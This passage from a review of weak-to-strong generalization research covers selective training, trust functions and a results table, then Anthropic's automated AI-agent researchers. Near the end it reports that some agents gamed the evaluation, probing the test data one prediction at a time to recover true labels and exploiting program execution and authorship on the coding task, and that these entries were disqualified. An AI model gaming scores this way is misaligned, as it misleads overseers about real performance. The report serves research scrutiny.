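*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and *Trust Functions* both use a trained model, instead of the supervisor's confidence, to decide when to use a weak label. The first estimates whether the student can answer correctly, and the second estimates whether the supervisor is right. Both models are trained on true labels.

In selective training, the student first answers school science questions from ARC and learns from the true answers to predict when it will be right. On the task itself, it trains on its own answer when it estimates a more than 80% chance of being right. For all other questions, it trains on the weak labels, with each label shifted slightly toward those of similar questions in the batch.

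With GPT-2 supervisors that were 65% to 67% accurate, this method beat plain finetuning by 5.4 points on SciQ, 2.8 on BoolQ and 3.1 on CosmosQA. Its lead over the confidence loss on SciQ was only 1.1 points, which could be chance if the test had about 1,000 questions.

Much of the benefit may come from the ARC labels themselves. In a test with Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trained a student on the ARC judgments and all the original weak labels, unchanged. This produced about three quarters of the full method's improvement over plain finetuning on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA. The judge doesn't transfer to every task. After training on ARC, it had a ROC AUC of 0.89 on SciQ but 0.48 on the math problems of GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing.

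A trust function is a small network that uses the supervisor's internal representation of its finished answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. For multiple-choice questions, the network learned from true answers to a different dataset, MMLU, and for math it learned from MATH. For chess, it learned from correct moves in the same collection of puzzles that supplied the weak labels.

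These are some results from *Trust Functions* for students much larger than their supervisors, along with one smaller math student:

| Task | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student | Before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2-1B | 43.1% | OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
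| Competition math | Qwen3-1.7B | 4.27% | Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B | 6.9% | Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Most of the multiple-choice questions had four options, so the supervisors on those tasks scored far above chance. The math supervisor scored 4.27% on the hard test problems, but it may have solved a larger share of the training problems.

The paper's "recovery" differs from PGR because it is measured from the student's score before training, like Hase and colleagues' "supervision gap recovered". This makes it the more demanding measure here. In the second row, random weak labels have a recovery of 87% but a PGR of 97%, and the untrained student would already have a PGR of 78%.

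The first row is the best evidence for the method. Random weak labels improved the student by less than a point, while trusted weak labels improved it by seven points, almost as much as true labels did. The trust function evidently extracted usable information from the supervisor about which of its answers were right.

The chess row is harder to interpret. Even random labels from a supervisor with 6.9% accuracy improved the student nearly as much as true labels did, whereas OpenAI's smallest chess supervisors produced almost no gain. Every untrained model scored 0.0% on this test, probably because none used the required answer format, so part of the improvement may just come from learning that format.

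Filtering also changed which puzzles the student saw. About 95% of the retained moves were correct, so the student was no longer learning from poor labels. When the researchers corrected the remaining 5%, the student scored 43.6%, compared with 39.9% when trained on true labels for other puzzles. The choice of puzzles therefore mattered more than the supervisor's moves. The retained puzzles were easier on average, but random labels on puzzles of matching difficulty did not help the largest students.

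Anyone with enough true labels to train a trust function could also finetune the student on them directly. The paper's main comparisons don't include that baseline, so it is unclear how much the weak labels add to the true ones. Trust functions also became less reliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen and colleagues used nine AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to look for better ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. All three tasks were binary classification: predicting which of two chat responses people preferred, whether a math solution was correct, and whether a program was correct.

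The agents developed their methods on the chat task. Human researchers had reached a PGR of 23% on this task by tuning methods including plain finetuning and training only on confident labels. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues don't give the supervisor's accuracy, so the result can't count as a success with a near-chance supervisor, though it might be one. They do describe five of the agents' methods step by step:

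| Method | PGR on chat | Information beyond the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a consistent answer in the student's representations | 93% | Student's representations; effect of swapping the responses |
| Correct the labels using the student's own preferences | 78% | Student's untrained preferences |
| Keep the labels that fit the student's representations | 75% | Student's representations |
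| Train on the supervisor's confident half first, then on everything | 68% | None |
| Soften the labels that the student finds hard to learn | 62% | Student's predictions and training loss |

The best of these five methods first searches, without using any labels, for a direction in the student's representations that gives the opposite answer when the two responses are swapped. This search doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.

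Even near-chance labels could identify the correct end of the direction. If the direction is right on 80% of pairs and the labels are independently right on 52%, the two agree on 51.2%. With 10,000 pairs, the majority would indicate the correct end about 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that the labels' errors are independent of the direction's errors, which may not hold. A preference for the longer response also reverses when the responses change places, so the direction could track length, and labels from a supervisor with the same preference would agree with it.

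The label-correcting method starts from the student's untrained preference and adjusts it according to how reliable the supervisor seems on that kind of example. With p as the student's probability for an answer that the supervisor also chose, and a as the supervisor's estimated accuracy, a simplified version is

corrected odds = p / (1 − p) · a / (1 − a)

If the student gives an answer a probability of 0.70 and an 80% accurate supervisor agrees, the corrected probability is 0.90. If the supervisor disagrees, it is 0.37. With a 52% accurate supervisor, the corrected probabilities are 0.72 and 0.68, so the corrected label is nearly always the student's own choice.

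The fourth method is a partial exception to this pattern, because it uses only the supervisor's confidence and still reached 68%. This suggests that the order of weak labels in the student's training can matter a lot, at least when the supervisor's confidence is informative.

These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as many answers as they liked for scoring on the test data, and even legitimate methods were selected through repeated scoring on it. Some agents exploited this by changing one prediction at a time and watching the PGR to discover the true label. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked, or grouped them by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were usually right. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

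The tests on other tasks are better evidence, although the researchers allowed some retuning. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 94% on math and 47% on code. A second method reached 75% on math but made results worse on code, where the student's answers before training were much poorer.

The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar problem. Anthropic describes the method in its summary as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method, which had reached 78% on chat. It improved Sonnet 4 by half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute the small gain to the untrained model's preferences between responses, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences might have worked.
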